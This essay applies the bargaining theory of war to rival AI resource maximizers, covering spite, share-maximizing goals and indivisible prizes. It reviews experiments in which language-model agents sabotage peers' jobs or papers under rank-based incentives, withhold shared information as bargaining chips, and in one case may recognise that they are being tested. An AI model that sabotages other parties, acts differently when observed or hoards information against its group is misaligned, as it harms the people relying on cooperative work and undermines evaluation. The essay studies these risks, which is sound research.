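# Whether costly conflict always leaves a bargaining range between rival resource maximizers

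## What does the argument claim, and what does it assume?

In political science, the bargaining theory of war treats armed conflict as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, perhaps territory, oil or control of a government, and they can divide it by agreement or by force. Fighting uses up soldiers, weapons and often part of what is in dispute. The two sides could have agreed beforehand to whatever division the war produces, and kept what the war consumed. This observation leads to the theory's main result, which is that under conditions that are fairly easy to state, there is always some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. The theory then has to explain why wars happen anyway.

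The same reasoning applies to any two agents that compete for resources, not just states. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Humans build an AI that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to convert it into thumbtacks, and the two meet. Neither is hostile to the other, but every ton of material one uses is a ton the other cannot have, so both might be tempted to fight. Alexander says that if they do, the loser may be wiped out, both must put resources into arms that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks, and even the winner may end up badly weakened.

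An agent of this kind is a resource maximizer, which means it values outcomes by how much matter, energy or other resource it ends up controlling. The simplest resource maximizer is also risk-neutral, so it values 500 units for certain the same as an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. Two such agents have rival claims when each wants the same resources for itself but is indifferent to the other's loss as such. In pure opposition, by contrast, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss in every outcome, so no outcome is better for both than any other. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs are not in pure opposition, even though the stock of matter is fixed, because a war would leave some of that matter with neither of them.

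In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) uses the term "inefficiency puzzle" for the question of why rivals fight even though war leaves them less to divide. There is usually some division of what existed before the war that would have given each side more than fighting did. In another piece, Powell compares this to a question economists ask about strikes. The firm loses output and the workers lose wages, and both know this beforehand, so the puzzle is why they don't agree at the start to the contract they eventually sign.

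Scholars of war once saw no puzzle here because they viewed war as a means to an end. In their view, the victor gains something worth more than the war cost, and that gain explains the decision to fight. IGCC (2025), the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, compares the later shift to the bargaining view with the Copernican Revolution, in form though not in importance. An article by the political scientist James Fearon did the most to bring about this shift.

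### A hundred dollars and a twenty-dollar war

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) explains his result with an example of two people who have $100 to divide. If they agree on a split, each keeps the agreed share. Either can instead start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100.

For each player, war is worth $50 (half of $100) minus the $20 cost, or $30. A risk-neutral player should therefore refuse any offer below $30 and accept any offer above it. Any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than fighting. In whole dollars, each player's share can be anything from $31 to $69.

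The two players together expect to get $60 from war, out of the $100 at stake. The other $40 is their combined cost of fighting, and it equals the width of the range of possible agreements, which runs from $30 to $70.

### The general result

Fearon then replaces the dollars with a scale from 0 to 1. Side A gets a share x of the disputed thing, and side B gets the rest, 1 − x. A values its share at u_A(x), and B values its share at u_B(1 − x). Fearon scales both functions so that getting nothing is worth 0 and getting everything is worth 1. Both functions rise continuously with the share and are weakly concave, which means that each extra unit is worth no more to a side than the unit before it.

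In the argument, war is a costly lottery. A wins with probability p, the winner takes the whole resource, which is worth 1, and the sides bear costs of c_A and c_B, both greater than zero. A's expected value from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A, which is p − c_A. B's is 1 − p − c_B.

The claim is that some division is always better than war for both sides. The quickest proof is to try the division that matches the odds and gives A the share p. A concave curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1 is never below the straight line between those points, so u_A(p) is at least p, which is more than A's war payoff, p − c_A. Similarly, u_B(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, which is more than B's war payoff, 1 − p − c_B. Both sides therefore strictly prefer this division to war. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) also use this proof in *Causes of War*, their survey of the field.

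Fearon's own proof establishes an interval of acceptable divisions rather than a single point. He takes any number ε smaller than both costs and shows by the same steps that every share within ε of p is acceptable, as long as it stays between 0 and 1.

If both sides are risk-neutral, A prefers a share x to war when x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers the remaining share to war when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, or equivalently when x is less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. The smallest share a side would accept rather than fight is its floor, which economists call its reservation value. A's floor is p − c_A, and B's is 1 − p − c_B. When p is 0.5 and both costs are 0.2, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7, as in the $100 example.

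Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the stakes, so a war that costs $20 has a cost of 0.2 when the stakes are $100 but only 0.02 when they are $1,000. Two states with little to win from each other therefore face high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage. Concavity makes the proof work, and it also widens the bargaining range, because a risk-averse side dislikes the gamble in war as well as its costs. Suppose the value each side places on its share rises with the square root of that share. Each then values an even chance of winning everything no more than a guaranteed quarter, so with even odds both would accept any split between a quarter and three quarters, even if war were free.

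A resource maximizer cares about war only for its effect on expected holdings, so Powell's way of writing the cost is more convenient here. He has war destroy a fraction d of the disputed resources instead of giving each side a separate cost. The winner then takes 1 − d and the loser takes nothing, so A's floor becomes p(1 − d) and B's becomes (1 − p)(1 − d). The floors add up to 1 − d out of a total of 1, which leaves a bargaining range of width d, the fraction war would destroy, whatever the odds of winning. In Fearon's notation, A's cost is pd and B's is (1 − p)d, because each side bears the loss in proportion to its chance of winning.

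Suppose that A and B dispute 1,000 units, that A would win a war with probability p = 0.7, and that the war would destroy a fraction d = 0.2 of the units. The winner would collect 800 units, so A expects 0.7 × 800 = 560 from fighting and B expects 0.3 × 800 = 240. B will not settle for less than 240, so A cannot get more than 760 by agreement. Both sides prefer a settlement to war if A's share is between 560 and 760, though at each endpoint one of them is indifferent. This range is 200 units wide, which is the number of units the war would destroy.

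| A's share | B's share | A's gain over war | B's gain over war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | −60 | 260 |
| 560 | 440 | 0 | 200 |
| 660 | 340 | 100 | 100 |
| 700 | 300 | 140 | 60 |
| 760 | 240 | 200 | 0 |
| 800 | 200 | 240 | −40 |

In every row the two gains add up to 200. An even split of the resources is outside the range because A expects to get more by fighting. The range does include an even split of the savings, which gives A 660 and B 340, and a split by the odds of winning, which gives A 700 and B 300. The argument shows only that the range contains at least one split, and doesn't determine which one the rivals would choose.

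The range doesn't depend on who holds the units at the start either. Say that A holds 400 of them and B holds 600. A is dissatisfied, since it expects 560 from a war, so B has to give up at least 160 units to keep the peace. That leaves B with 440, against the 240 it could expect from fighting. Powell shows that this holds generally. If B offers A exactly A's floor, A is no better off than it would be after a war, so everything saved by not fighting goes to B. However far the present holdings are from what A demands, B does better by conceding, as long as d is above zero and B knows A's floor.

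In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this version of the model to a conflict between AI systems and humanity. He uses even odds and d = 0.2, which makes a war worth 0.4 to each side. He gives the bargaining range as p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − d), but with his numbers both equal 0.4, which would leave a single point. The second expression is the smallest share B would accept, so it must be subtracted from 1 to find the most A can get. The correct range for A's share is 0.4 to 0.6.

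### When both sides expect to gain from war

An obvious objection is that many wars looked like good bets to the people who started them. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita formalized this objection in an influential model, in which war can be rational when each side expects more from fighting than from peace.

Both sides can expect to gain more from war than from remaining at peace, if "remaining at peace" means leaving things as they are. Suppose 1,000 units lie unclaimed between A and B, and neither gets any without a war. If A correctly expects 560 from a war and B correctly expects 240, both prefer war to the status quo. But leaving things as they are is only one way not to fight, and both would do better still by dividing the units, with 660 for A and 340 for B. War cannot be the best that two rational sides can do here, because their expectations from it add up to 800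 and there are 1,000 units to share. If A and B already held all 1,000 units between them and agreed on the odds, they could not both prefer war even to the status quo. Their holdings would add up to 1,000 and their expectations from war to 800, so at least one of them would expect to lose by fighting.

Fearon traces the confusion to two meanings of "inefficient". Historians often separate wanted wars from unwanted ones, and many scholars suppose that a wanted war happens because no settlement exists that both sides would prefer. This claim concerns inefficiency before the fact (*ex ante*). A war is inefficient in this sense if, when the sides are deciding, there is a deal that both prefer to the gamble of fighting. A war is inefficient after the fact (*ex post*) if the sides could have reached the same final outcome with smaller losses. Any war that causes losses is inefficient in this second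 sense, even if the losses are small or the victor is happy to have fought, unless the sides enjoy fighting for its own sake.

Suppose that, in the running example, the war takes place and A wins. A now has 800 units, more than the 760 that B would ever have conceded, so A has no reason to regret fighting. The war was still wasteful, because if B had handed over everything without fighting, A would have 1,000 units and B would be no worse off than it is now. But B had a 30% chance of winning, so it would never have agreed to that in advance. The argument therefore needs a further step to get from waste that appears only after the war to a deal that both sides want before it.

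The argument compares war with a costless lottery, a random draw that awards the prize with the same odds as war but destroys nothing. If A has a 0.7 chance of winning all 1,000 units and B has a 0.3 chance, the draw is worth 700 units to A and 300 to B, compared with 560 and 240 from war. Both sides know before they fight that war will be costly, and the draw lets them keep what war would destroy. A risk-neutral agent values a certain 700 units as much as a 0.7 chance of 1,000, and a risk-averse agent prefers the certain 700, so the two sides can skip the draw and divide the prize 700 to 300.

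Fearon makes the same complaint about two other familiar explanations. Kenneth Waltz held that wars occur because there is no world government to prevent them. Fearon grants that nothing stops a state from using force, but asks why it would want to when force is the costly option. Other writers explain some wars as preventive, meaning that a declining power attacks a rising one before it becomes too strong. But the rising power does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so Fearon asks why it does not appease the declining power with concessions now and more later. Fearon keeps both explanations in an altered form. The lack of a world government matters when it leaves two sides unable to rely on a particular deal that both would have preferred to war.

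### What the result takes for granted

Fearon calls three of his assumptions substantive and thinks none of them is particularly strong. Three more are built into the set-up. Together, they require that fighting has a cost and the sides mind it, that neither side values the other's loss, that neither is risk-seeking, that the prize is divisible, that the sides agree on the odds of winning, and that any division they agree on will last.

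Fearon assumes that both sides bear a cost, which is slightly more than the risk-neutral case needs. The range there is c_A + c_B wide, so even if fighting cost A nothing, B would still concede something to avoid the war. The range closes only if one side enjoys fighting more than the other dislikes it. Between resource maximizers, any d above zero leaves a range, though it may be too small to notice. If the war over the 1,000 units destroyed a thousandth of them, the range would be one unit wide.

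The argument implicitly assumes that each side is indifferent to the other's losses. In its notation, A's value depends only on A's share, so B's ruin is worth nothing to A. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, considers AGIs (AI systems with broadly human capabilities) for which this assumption fails. An agent that behaved as though it were minimizing the other's utility might not see conflict as a loss at all. Clifton thinks such an extreme case is unlikely, but milder spite has a similar effect, because harm to the other side offsets part of the agent's own losses.

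Fearon assumes that neither side seeks risk, meaning that each likes an even split at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. A leader who preferred the gamble would resemble a compulsive gambler, willing to keep betting until the state was gone. Fearon doubts that there have been many such leaders, though he allows that Hitler may have been one. The assumption is plausible because of what heads of state are normally like, above all their wish to stay in power. It may not hold for an agent with some other goal, for which half of the resources may be worth far less than half as much as all of them. Risk-neutral resource maximizers satisfy the assumption, but only because they are defined as risk-neutral.

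Divisibility seems like the easy assumption when the prize is matter or energy, which come in very small pieces, but it is harder to grant for a throne or any other prize that is useful only whole. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle leave no acceptable settlement, while Powell maintains that a bargaining range exists whenever fighting is costly, even if the prize can't be divided.

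Fearon's argument assumes a single true probability that A would win, though the two sides may estimate it differently. If each player in the $100 example felt sure of victory, each would hold out for $80 and no split would satisfy both. The bargaining range would still exist, because it depends on the true odds, but neither player would see it. A taste for the other's loss, by contrast, can eliminate the range.

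Lastly, Fearon's model ends once A receives its share x, but in reality A could take its 660 units and then attack for the rest. Baliga and Sjöström point out that without an advantage to striking first, a compromise that both sides prefer to war needs no binding treaty, because each side would rather keep its share than fight. A split is stable in this sense if neither side gains by breaking it with an attack. In the running example, an attack after the deal is the same gamble as the war that the deal averted, worth 560 to A and 240 to B, so every division in the bargaining range is also stable. The bargaining range and the set of stable splits differ as soon as an attacker can do better later than it could have done in an open war at the start, for instance because surprise helps or because one side has grown stronger.

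Baliga and Sjöström list further simplifications in the models they survey, and note that other researchers have relaxed all of them. In these models, each side is a single actor with a single set of preferences, nobody misperceives anything or reasons badly, peace requires no spending on arms, and a war ends the game. An agent with one goal is almost by definition a single actor, unlike any government. Fearon explicitly sets aside the case of leaders who enjoy a war's benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. The assumption that peace requires no spending on arms is much harder to justify, and Powell drops it later in his article.

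### Existing, holding and being found

Fearon's theorem shows only that, under these conditions, there is a settlement both sides prefer to war. It does not show that the two sides would find that settlement or keep to it once agreed, and either failure can lead to war even when a bargaining range exists. The theorem alone therefore does not imply that advanced AI systems would compromise.

A settlement that both sides prefer to war may still not hold. If A and B divide the units 660 to 340, but a surprise attack would raise A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.9, the attack is worth 0.9 × 800 = 720 to A. A will therefore break the agreement, and B, which can foresee this, has no reason to sign it. Both still prefer 660 and 340 to an open war at the original odds. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war but at least one would later gain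 by breaking it.

Two sides may fail to find a settlement even when one exists and would hold. Fearon attributes this to private information, meaning facts about one side's strength or willingness to fight that the other side does not know. A side may have good reason to hide such facts or lie about them, because it can demand more if it seems stronger than it is.

Missing information and commitment problems can look alike from outside, and Powell gives a historical case in which telling them apart changes the explanation. Britain spent much of the 1930s unsure how much Hitler wanted. If that uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning more should have brought a settlement nearer. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident about the kind of adversary it faced and concluded that it was not willing to satisfy Hitler. A few days before the war, Lord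 Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell looks to commitment problems, alone or combined with missing information, to explain wars of this kind.

Clifton applies the same separation to AGIs. The theorem does not apply to conflict that is not costly to the agents, so Clifton treats it separately. For costly conflict, Clifton lists private information and the inability to commit, as Fearon does, and adds miscoordination, which can occur even when both sides know everything and could keep any promise they made. Suppose that A irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets at least 740 units, at the same moment that B commits to fight unless it gets at least 400. Each side would have accepted the other's demand on its own rather than go to war, but the two demands add up to 1,140 units, which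 is more than there is to divide.

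## Does the argument hold when each side wants the other to lose?

The bargaining argument depends on an agreement that leaves both sides better off than war would. No such agreement exists when the two sides' interests are purely opposed, however much war destroys. Game theorists call such a contest zero-sum because the two sides' values add up to the same total in every outcome, including war. If a settlement is worth 50 more to A than war, it is worth 50 less to B. Destruction can't hurt both sides, because anything that lowers A's value raises B's by the same amount.

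For rivals who each want only as much of a fixed stock as they can get, the choice among divisions is zero-sum, but the choice between dividing and fighting is not, because war destroys units that either could have held. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of interacting AI systems, notes that people tend to mistake their interactions for zero-sum ones, and that this "fixed-pie error" impedes negotiation. Yet the survey gives agents competing for a limited resource as an example of "fundamentally opposed" objectives. Those agents' objectives are only partly opposed, unless each also values the other's loss.

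### How much spite closes the range

Most hostility falls between indifference and pure opposition. The following derivation adds spite to Powell's version of the model and does not come from the literature. Each side values its own holdings minus s times the other side's holdings, where s is its spite weight. A side with s = 0 is an ordinary resource maximizer. For a side with s = 0.5, losing one unit is as bad as its rival gaining two.

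If A and B agree instead of fighting, the units that war would have destroyed have to go to someone. A gains 1 for each of these saved units that it receives and loses s_A for each one that B receives. Suppose A gets a fraction f of them. A is better off than in a war when f is greater than s_A × (1 − f), which means when f is greater than s_A/(1 + s_A). A's floor is therefore its expected holdings from war plus that fraction of the saved units:

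A's floor = p(1 − d) + d × s_A/(1 + s_A)

B's floor is (1 − p)(1 − d) + d × s_B/(1 + s_B) by the same steps. Subtracting both floors from 1 gives the width of the bargaining range:

width = d × [1 − s_A/(1 + s_A) − s_B/(1 + s_B)]

Multiplying the bracket by (1 + s_A)(1 + s_B) gives 1 − s_A × s_B, so the range has a positive width exactly when s_A × s_B is below 1. The table applies this to the running example, with 1,000 units, p = 0.7 and d = 0.2.

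| A's spite weight | B's spite weight | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 560 | 760 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 627 | 693 | 67 |
| 1 | 1 | 660 | 660 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 710 | 760 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 710 | 720 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 710 | 693 | none |

When both weights are 1, each side values its lead over the other. The two values always add up to zero, which is pure opposition. Weights of 2 and 0.5 have the same effect, because B's value is then minus one half of A's, so any outcome that is better for A is worse for B. Opposition is therefore pure whenever the two weights multiply to 1.

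Beyond that threshold, both sides want destruction. Suppose both weights are 2 and each side throws away 100 of its own units. Each loses 100 and counts the other's loss as a gain of 200. Two such agents could both find an agreement to destroy part of the stock better than war, but no division of all 1,000 units would satisfy them both.

Spite on only one side is much less dangerous. If B is an ordinary resource maximizer, the bargaining range is 50 units when A's weight is 3, 20 when it is 9 and 2 when it is 99. The range closes only in the limit, where A cares about nothing except keeping B's holdings down. B would still concede everything above the 240 units it expects from war. That deal leaves B no better off than war would and gives A the 200 units war would have destroyed, so A prefers it to fighting as long as it values its own holdings at all.

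Spite that is too mild to close the bargaining range still leaves less room for mistakes. Suppose A overestimates its chance of winning at 0.8. Without spite, A would hold out for 640 units and B would concede up to 760, so they could still settle. If both sides have a spite weight of 0.5, A holds out for about 707 and B concedes at most 693, so they fight. Clifton argues more generally that such preferences worsen every other cause of conflict, including private information and the inability to commit, because they shrink the set of outcomes that both agents prefer to fighting.

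### Agents that want the largest share of what survives

An agent can be indifferent to destruction without wanting anyone to lose. A share maximizer, for example, cares only about the fraction it holds of whatever is left, so it values 400 units out of 800 as much as 500 out of 1,000. War is worth p to this agent because it has probability p of ending up with everything that survives. The size of d makes no difference as long as something survives.

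In the running example, if A is a share maximizer, its floor is 700 units instead of 560. If B is also a share maximizer, its floor is 300. The floors add up to 1,000, so the range shrinks to a single point at which both sides are indifferent between agreeing and fighting. This is another case of pure opposition, because two shares of the same total always add up to one, but it requires both sides to be share maximizers. If B is an ordinary resource maximizer, it will accept anything above 240, so A's portion can range from 700 to 760.

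The result depends on the total against which the agent measures its share. An agent that wants the largest share of the original 1,000 units, including those destroyed in the war, is just a resource maximizer. A third party also changes the result. Suppose C holds another 1,000 units and stays out of the war, and A and B each want the largest share of what all three hold. A war between A and B now shrinks both their shares relative to C's. A's floor falls to about 622 units and B's to about 267, which reopens a bargaining range of about 111 units.

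Concern for relative power can make an ordinary resource maximizer act almost like a share maximizer. Suppose that a later contest will award 100,000 further units, and that each side's chance of winning it equals its share of what survives now. One percentage point of share is then worth 1,000 units, as much as the entire present stock. The bargaining range between A and B narrows from 200 units to about 2, although neither side is spiteful. This happens only if the present war leaves the later prize intact and the two sides cannot agree now on how to divide it. If they could agree, they would be bargaining over all 101,000 units, and they would fight only if they expected war to be better than a division of the whole.

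### Where such preferences could come from

Preferences like these can seem contrived, because a goal such as making paperclips contains no term for anyone else's losses and a developer has little reason to add one. Clifton accepts much of this, and considers both pure spite and a second extreme, unforgivingness, quite unlikely. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. One such agent need not cause a war. If A insists on 740 units, an ordinary B will take the remaining 260, which is more than the 240 it expects from fighting. But if B is also unforgiving and insists on 400, they fight as they would if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to make one.

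Clifton treats both cases as the ends of a spectrum of "conflict-prone preferences", and its milder parts are harder to dismiss. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define a spiteful agent as one that intrinsically wants, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. They report that a general, unconditional wish to impose large costs on others is rare in humans, while a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous and hostility to outsiders is widespread. A vengeful agent might have a spite weight of zero in a first negotiation and a high one after an offer it finds insulting.

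Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce spite. These include learning it from human examples and overgeneralizing from situations where punishment made sense. An agent might also acquire spite because it works as a commitment device. In the table, for example, a weight of 3 raises A's floor from 560 to 710, so a B that knows this and wants peace has to concede at least 710. A selection process based only on how many units agents end up with would then favor the spiteful A. The advantage disappears if B develops the same weight, because their floors then total 1,100 and they fight. It also disappears if B cannot tell that A is spiteful. Macé and colleagues cite a theoretical result that selection does not favor such preferences when other agents cannot observe them.

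The remaining way for rivals to end up wanting each other to lose is selection on relative performance. If a training process keeps whichever agent scores highest, an agent can improve its chances by lowering a rival's score, even if its own score also falls somewhat. Tournaments create the same incentive among people who have no ill will toward each other. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a contest in which players occasionally get a chance to lower an opponent's score by 100 points, undetected and without losing any points themselves. A player rewarded only for its own points has no reason to do this, but a player rewarded for its rank always does and would even give up a small amount of its own score to do it.

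Oesterheld points out that a ranking between two contestants is fully zero-sum, and that harming a randomly chosen opponent matters less as the field grows. Suppose agents are selected for the gap between their own score and the average score of the others, and come to want exactly what they are selected for. In a group of N agents, each then has a spite weight of 1/(N − 1) toward any other, and the spite formula gives a bargaining range of width d × (1 − 2/N) between any two. In the running example, the width is zero for two agents, 100 units for four and 180 for twenty. A large field offers less protection if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognize each other, because their encounters are again zero-sum. Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants into two groups, have each play only against the other group, and rank entrants only within their own group,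 so that nobody competes in the rankings with anyone they could harm.

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviors spread when successful ones reproduce more, gives this reasoning some support. Spite is hard to explain in this theory because a spiteful act harms the actor and brings no direct benefit, yet biologists have observed it in organisms from microbes to humans. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026) lists conditions that earlier models found to favor spite, including small populations, harm to individuals less related to the actor than average, and meeting unlike types more often than chance would predict. Much of this work uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A rejection is like a war with d = 1, so a responder with a spite weight of 0.5 rejects any offer below a third of the total. In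 a model of this game, *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) found that spite became rarer in larger populations when selection was strong, which is the same direction as the result for tournaments.

### What language models have done

Developers already use zero-sum training. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by having them play two-player zero-sum games against copies of themselves, and reported gains in general reasoning. Other methods reward one agent directly for another's failure. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that when researchers apply such training to games that are not zero-sum, the adversary learns to act against its own interests in the game to lower its partner's reward. A purely spiteful agent is therefore easy to train deliberately, but it is much less clear whether training for something else would produce one.

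The closest experimental match to a spite weight is in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026). Two copies of the same model each had to finish a software release before a deadline, using shared computing capacity. Each was assigned only its own release but could cancel the other's jobs, which would cut the other's score from 100 to 0. In one condition, the instructions tied an agent's payoff to its own score. In the other, the payoff was 50 points plus half the difference between its score and the other's, which amounts to a spite weight of exactly 1. Kanchi also varied whether the agent's list of options showed the harmful action and whether the list stated the action's effect. Each model played 52 episodes per condition.

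| Episodes with harm to the peer, out of 52 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-score pay, action listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own-score pay, action and effect listed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Score-gap pay, action listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Score-gap pay, action and effect listed | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No model harmed its peer in any condition where the list omitted the action, even though the tool for it remained available. On a similar task, two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did no harm in 100 episodes across both of Kanchi's test environments. They mostly cited harm and fairness, though Opus 5.5 may have recognized that it was in a test. These results show that a spiteful incentive can produce spiteful conduct in a model with no hostile instructions, but not that the models had spiteful preferences of their own, because the incentive came from the prompt.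 The agent that started behind never finished its own release in any of the 1,247 episodes, so it had no measurable score to lose by sabotaging its peer, and even a tiny spite weight would have made harm attractive.

Experiments in which a model must give up points to harm its peer come closer to measuring the weight. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose among fixed allocations of points to themselves and a peer. One menu offered 5 and 7, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6, with the model's own points first. An agent with no spite takes the first option. By the formula for spite weights, the second becomes best above a weight of 1/6, the third above 2/3 and the fourth above 3/4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept to the second option, while Llama 4 Maverick moved to options that heavily penalized its peer but also reduced its own points. Grok-3-mini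 mostly maximized its own points. The weights are only suggestive, since the peer's moves were hypothetical and the prompts showed who was ahead. A model could also choose the second option just to avoid finishing behind.

Agents in *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which language models compete for jobs that earn them energy, behaved more like ordinary resource maximizers. Sabotage took few resources but used up the agent's turn, and the agents rarely gave up a chance to earn in order to hurt a competitor. Agents that belonged to a group were more willing to sabotage rivals in *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), which simulated peer review among fifty agents. Ten of them belonged to two rings whose members could favor each other's papers. In two versions of the experiment, ring members sabotaged rivals' papers at 75% and 80% of their opportunities, compared with 12% and 20% for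 reviewers outside the rings. A ring gains from keeping outsiders' papers out, but the paper reports more sabotage than this incentive explains and connects it to the in-group bias found in other studies of language models.

Agents can also withhold help that they could give at no loss to themselves. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximize the group's total revenue and gave each copy information that the others needed. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, but 95% when software answered every request automatically, so the problem lay mainly in sharing. Its private reasoning described pieces of information as bargaining chips. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared nearly tripled its output, which suggests that any spite was slight. However, an agent that put a weight of 1 on a rival's losses would still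 have withheld a piece if doing so blocked a rival's $10,000 task. Hiding the other agents' revenues, along with some other information, also helped o3 and several other models but made Claude Sonnet 4 do worse. Comparison with rivals may therefore explain part of the withholding in some models.

None of these behavioral tests changed how the models were trained. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that El and Zou did change the training, and found more harmful behavior in agents after competitive fine-tuning for audience approval. Harmful behavior is a broader category than spite, since an agent can deceive an audience without caring what its rivals lose. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, it is largely unknown whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more conflict-prone than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether the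 effect survives later training. The answer would matter most for agents from the same training process, since they would probably acquire similar spite weights, and a weight of 1 on each side is enough to close the range.

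## What if the prize cannot be divided, or a share of it is worth little?

Two agents can fail to find a division that suits them both even if they bear each other no ill will. The prize may be indivisible, so that one side gets all of it and the other gets nothing. Or it may divide easily into shares that are worth little. For example, an agent that needs 600 units to build the one machine it cares about has no use for 500. In either case, the agents could draw lots for the whole prize instead of fighting over it. Powell's claim that costly fighting always leaves a bargaining range depends on that possibility.

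### A prize in one piece

Suppose the 1,000 units in the running example form a single object that only one side can have. A expects the equivalent of 560 units from a war and B expects 240, so whichever side goes without the object would rather fight. Any share for A between 560 and 760 would still satisfy both sides, but A's share can only be 0 or 1,000. Fearon accepts indivisibility as a coherent explanation of war.

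A prize that comes in a few large pieces is less likely to prevent a deal than one that cannot be divided at all. Two blocks of 500 leave no acceptable division, but with four blocks of 250, A can take three and leave B with 250, 10 more than B's floor. Some division always works if each block is smaller than the amount the war would destroy, because the gaps between possible divisions are then smaller than the bargaining range. Fearon therefore says that rational war over such a prize requires small costs of fighting and some bad luck. This obstacle hardly ever arises for matter and energy.

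Even an indivisible prize may not be a serious obstacle if the rivals own other things. A could take the prize and pay B from its other holdings, and any payment worth between 240 and 440 units would leave both better off than war. Fearon points out that princes often bought and sold land before the age of nationalism, and that President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also link two disputes so that each side wins one, or they can take turns. A quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, and Fearon supposes that nobody thought of giving the Hapsburg three years and the Hohenzollern one. Alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to work at home. Fearon thinks that domestic politics of this kind usually does more than the nature of the prize to make a dispute indivisible.

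Other scholars take indivisibility more seriously. Powell cites Hassner, who believes that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and Goddard, who argues that territory comes to seem indivisible because of how rivals justify their claims while bargaining. A also cannot make a large enough side payment to B if the prize is nearly everything there is and A has fewer than 240 units of anything else.

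### When half is worth less than half

Now suppose the prize is perfectly divisible, but each side values its holdings by the square of its share. Half the units are worth only a quarter as much as all of them. Such an agent is risk-seeking and would rather toss a coin for all 1,000 units, which is worth 0.5, than accept 700 for certain, which is worth 0.49.

Suppose A and B both have this goal, each would win a war with probability 0.5, and the war would destroy a fifth of the units. The winner would hold 0.8 of the original stock, which is worth 0.8² = 0.64, so war is worth 0.32 to each side. A certain share has the same value if it is √0.32, or about 57%, of the stock. Each side therefore demands at least 566 of the 1,000 units, and no division satisfies both because the two demands add up to 1,131. Fearon's proof fails here because an even split, which matches the odds of winning, is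 worth only 0.25 to each side, less than the 0.32 from war.

A coin toss for the undamaged stock would be worth 0.5 to each side, compared with 0.32 from war. Both sides would also prefer a biased toss to war, as long as A's chance of winning it is between 0.32 and 0.68.

The table repeats the calculation for other goals, with the same odds and destruction. A side's value is its share raised to the power in the first column, so a side is risk-averse if the power is below 1 and risk-seeking if it is above 1.

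| Power | Least each side accepts (units) | A's share in splits both prefer to war | A's chance in draws both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 to 800 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 to 600 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 459 | 459 to 541 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 504 | none | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 2 | 566 | none | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 3 | 635 | none | 0.26 to 0.74 |

As the exponent in the agents' utility function rises, acceptable splits of the stock disappear, but the range of acceptable lotteries for it widens. The range widens because a risk-seeking agent most values the last units it would win, and war destroys those units. With an exponent of 2, losing a fifth of the stock reduces its value to the winner by 36%.

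The table also shows that some splits can remain acceptable to both sides when they are mildly risk-seeking. The lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* reach the same result with winning chances of 2/5 and 3/5 and a loss of 1/5 for each side from war. Some splits remain at a power of 1.5, but none at 2. The power at which splits disappear is slightly higher than in the table because the notes treat the loss from war as a fixed amount of value to each side instead of as destroyed units. Splits also become possible again if war is destructive enough. At a power of 2 and even odds, it would have to destroy more than about 29% of the stock.

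A bargaining range can remain if only one side has such goals. If A's exponent is 2 and B is an ordinary resource maximizer, their floors are 566 and 400 units, which leaves a range of 34. If A's exponent were 3, there would be no range.

### Powell's costless lottery

Powell argues that a bargaining range remains even if the prize cannot be divided or a share of it is worth little, because the two sides can replace the war with a costless lottery. If A would win the war with probability p, a lottery that awards the whole territory with the same odds is worth p to A and 1 − p to B. War destroys a fraction d of that value, so both sides prefer the lottery whenever d is above zero.

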